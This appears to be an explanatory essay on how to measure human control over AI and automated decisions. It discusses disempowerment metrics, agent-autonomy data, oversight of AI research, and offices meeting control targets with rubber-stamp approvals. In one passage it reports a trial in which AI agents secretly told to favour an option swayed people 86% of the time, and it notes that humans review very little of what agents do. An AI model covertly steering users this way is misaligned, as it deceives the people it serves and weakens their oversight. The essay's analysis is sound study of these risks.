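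The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the loss of such skills as one of AI's risks to human autonomy. It discusses a study in which doctors found fewer tumours without AI after several months of working with it.

Losing a skill does not always matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The paper counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people needed it to understand their situation, judge what matters to them or act on their values. By that test, an office can safely forget how to add up fees by hand. Losing the ability to judge applications is harder to accept, because the office could no longer tell whether the software was judging them well.

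### Indicators that researchers have proposed

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, concluded in April 2026 that there were no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose three metrics based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach decisions. They look for decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

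In a panel of three people that decides by majority, each of the three pairs is a minimal coalition. If an AI system replaces one member, two of the three pairs include the AI, but every pair still includes a human. If AI systems replace two members, the two systems can decide without the remaining person. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who or what belongs to them. The worst case in their model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything.

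They also describe how panel members can lose power while keeping their votes. If an AI system chooses which three of 50 proposals reach the panel, the members may never see the one they would have preferred. Counts with a threshold such as "principal basis" can miss this, because the members still give their own reasons for choosing among the three.

For the licensing office, the result would depend on how researchers identified the coalitions. Under the formal rules, the officer alone is decisive in 8,000 cases in both the first year and the fifth, so a count based on those rules would not show the collapse in overrides. To detect it, researchers would need evidence of how officers behave, such as the planted errors or blind decisions.

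*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) has a formal index that comes closer to this. It takes what a person could achieve alone, judged by the goals they started with, and subtracts what they can expect to achieve with an AI adviser:

disempowerment = value achievable alone − expected value with the adviser

A positive result means the advice has left the person worse off by their own original standards. An office could approximate the first term from its blind decisions, though it would also have to agree on how to value each outcome. The index would be negative for officers whose software had improved, even if they followed it every time.

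Kulveit and colleagues suggest simpler political indicators, including the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts and policymaking, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Legislative complexity is a doubtful indicator because legislators wrote complicated laws long before they had AI. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society.

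Many of these figures measure adoption, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that adoption may be empowering. For example, people who have AI write all their code may be getting more of what they want. The post suggests also interviewing users, which would help, but people are not always good judges of their own position.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people started sending feedback. Users also rated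 these cases more favourably than the average conversation. People could therefore report more satisfaction with AI advice in surveys even as their situation got worse.

### How much freedom users give AI agents

AI companies can see how often people step in while a system is working, which most governments do not record. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's agents. It reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

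A measure based only on approvals would show people giving up control as they gained experience, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step in advance to watching and intervening when something went wrong. That seems plausible, although some interruptions were unrelated to supervision, as when the agent was slow or people already had what they needed.

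Figures for Anthropic's own staff resemble the licensing office's. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes improvement in the agent a more likely explanation for the fall than staff deference alone. The government counts don't include a success rate. This evidence isn't conclusive, since staff who check less may also miss failures.

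The study also covers business customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. In a sample of 998,481 actions, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications and could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. The study has a known denominator and a rough measure of reversibility, but it covers only one company's products, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

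The companies also measure how much of their own research AI has taken over. Anthropic uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI "leads" when agents do most of a task from a general request, while humans supervise and approve the result. Applying a fixed scale twice in six months shows change better than anything in the government inventories, though the company rates itself.

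The approval may still be a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Judging how much the agents influenced them also requires knowing how often people choose that option without an agent. Pistillo and colleagues also calculate that humans review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the leading companies, and leave most of the rest to automated monitors.

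Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a broader set of metrics for AI companies, including a survey of how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as which research to prioritise and whether to release a model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that the companies' published metrics do not test whether staff understand what the agents have done, and that the companies have not proposed any level of a metric at which they would stop or slow down. A government that adopted an indicator would also need to choose a level at which to act. If officers at the licensing office caught 60% of planted errors, someone would have to decide whether that was good enough.

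### When automation gives elected politicians more control

All these measures treat a decision that moves from an official to software as a possible loss of control. Two Dutch scholars of public administration, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, described the change differently in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). Using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples, they argued that automation moves discretion from front-line officials to the people who design the system. Officials used to judge each case, but the designers make their choices once, when they turn the law into software, and those choices apply to everybody.

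Automation can strengthen elected control. If parliament changes the income limit for a grant, a thousand officials may take months to apply the new limit consistently, and some may quietly ignore it. Software can apply it to every case the next morning. Switching to software would then raise the fully automated share of decisions while giving elected politicians more power over what happens to applicants.

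Turning law into software can also weaken human control. Laws are rarely precise enough to program directly, so designers have to decide what counts as a household or what evidence is sufficient. Few legislators will ever read the resulting code. Robodebt's income averaging was a choice of this kind, and because it was automated, it did far more harm than a single official making the same mistake would have done.

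Bovens and Zouridis wrote about systems with fixed rules. In a machine-learning system no person writes the rules, so nobody may be deliberately exercising some of the discretion. Kulveit and colleagues would add that politicians should not always get their way. Officials who can refuse unjust orders protect people from their government, and replacing them with a program that carries out every order removes that protection.

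The override rate does not show whether control over the rules has moved from parliament to a contractor, because officers who follow the rules closely produce the same rate in either case. An indicator of this shift would need to record who can change the rules, who approved the last change and how long it takes to reverse one. These facts are fairly easy to collect, and an office could report them for each system without counting any decisions.

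### Meeting a target with signatures

Once a government sets a target for human control, offices will have reasons to meet it with as little effort as possible. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also list mandatory human oversight as a possible remedy, but expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The incentive to get around a rule grows with the value lost by following it.

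Suppose the licensing office must bring its automated share down from 20% to zero. It could show an officer the 2,000 automated decisions in lists of 50, with a button to approve each list. After 40 clicks, the officer would have signed off on every decision without changing any outcome. This would not count as meaningful involvement under the British regulator's draft guidance, but in most of the inventories the office itself would decide how to classify the decisions.

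A minimum override rate would be worse. With a 5% target, officers would have to overrule at least 400 of the 8,000 recommendations. If only 80 were wrong, they would have to overrule 320 correct ones to make the office look independent, and some applicants would lose licences they deserved.

A target for catching planted errors is harder to meet without actually checking decisions, provided an outside body chooses the errors and keeps them secret. It would still miss some failures because, according to a comment on the LessWrong post about measuring disempowerment, an institution's incentives can make oversight fail even when it could have worked. Staff may notice a fault and do nothing because they fear liability, or managers may respond too slowly. The office would therefore also have to record what happened after each error was caught, including how long it took to correct the decision.

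Governments are starting to make promises that depend on measures like these. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain wants an international agreement on this principle during its 2027 G20 presidency. Burnham was mainly concerned about AI that could build its own successors. The first of four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

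That wording is specific enough to test. Testing whether people can tell when a system is going wrong requires giving them errors and counting how many they notice, and testing whether they can step in requires switching the system off to see whether the work continues. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. If those standards only required a human to approve important decisions, an organisation could comply in the same way as the licensing office, by having someone click "approve" 40 times.
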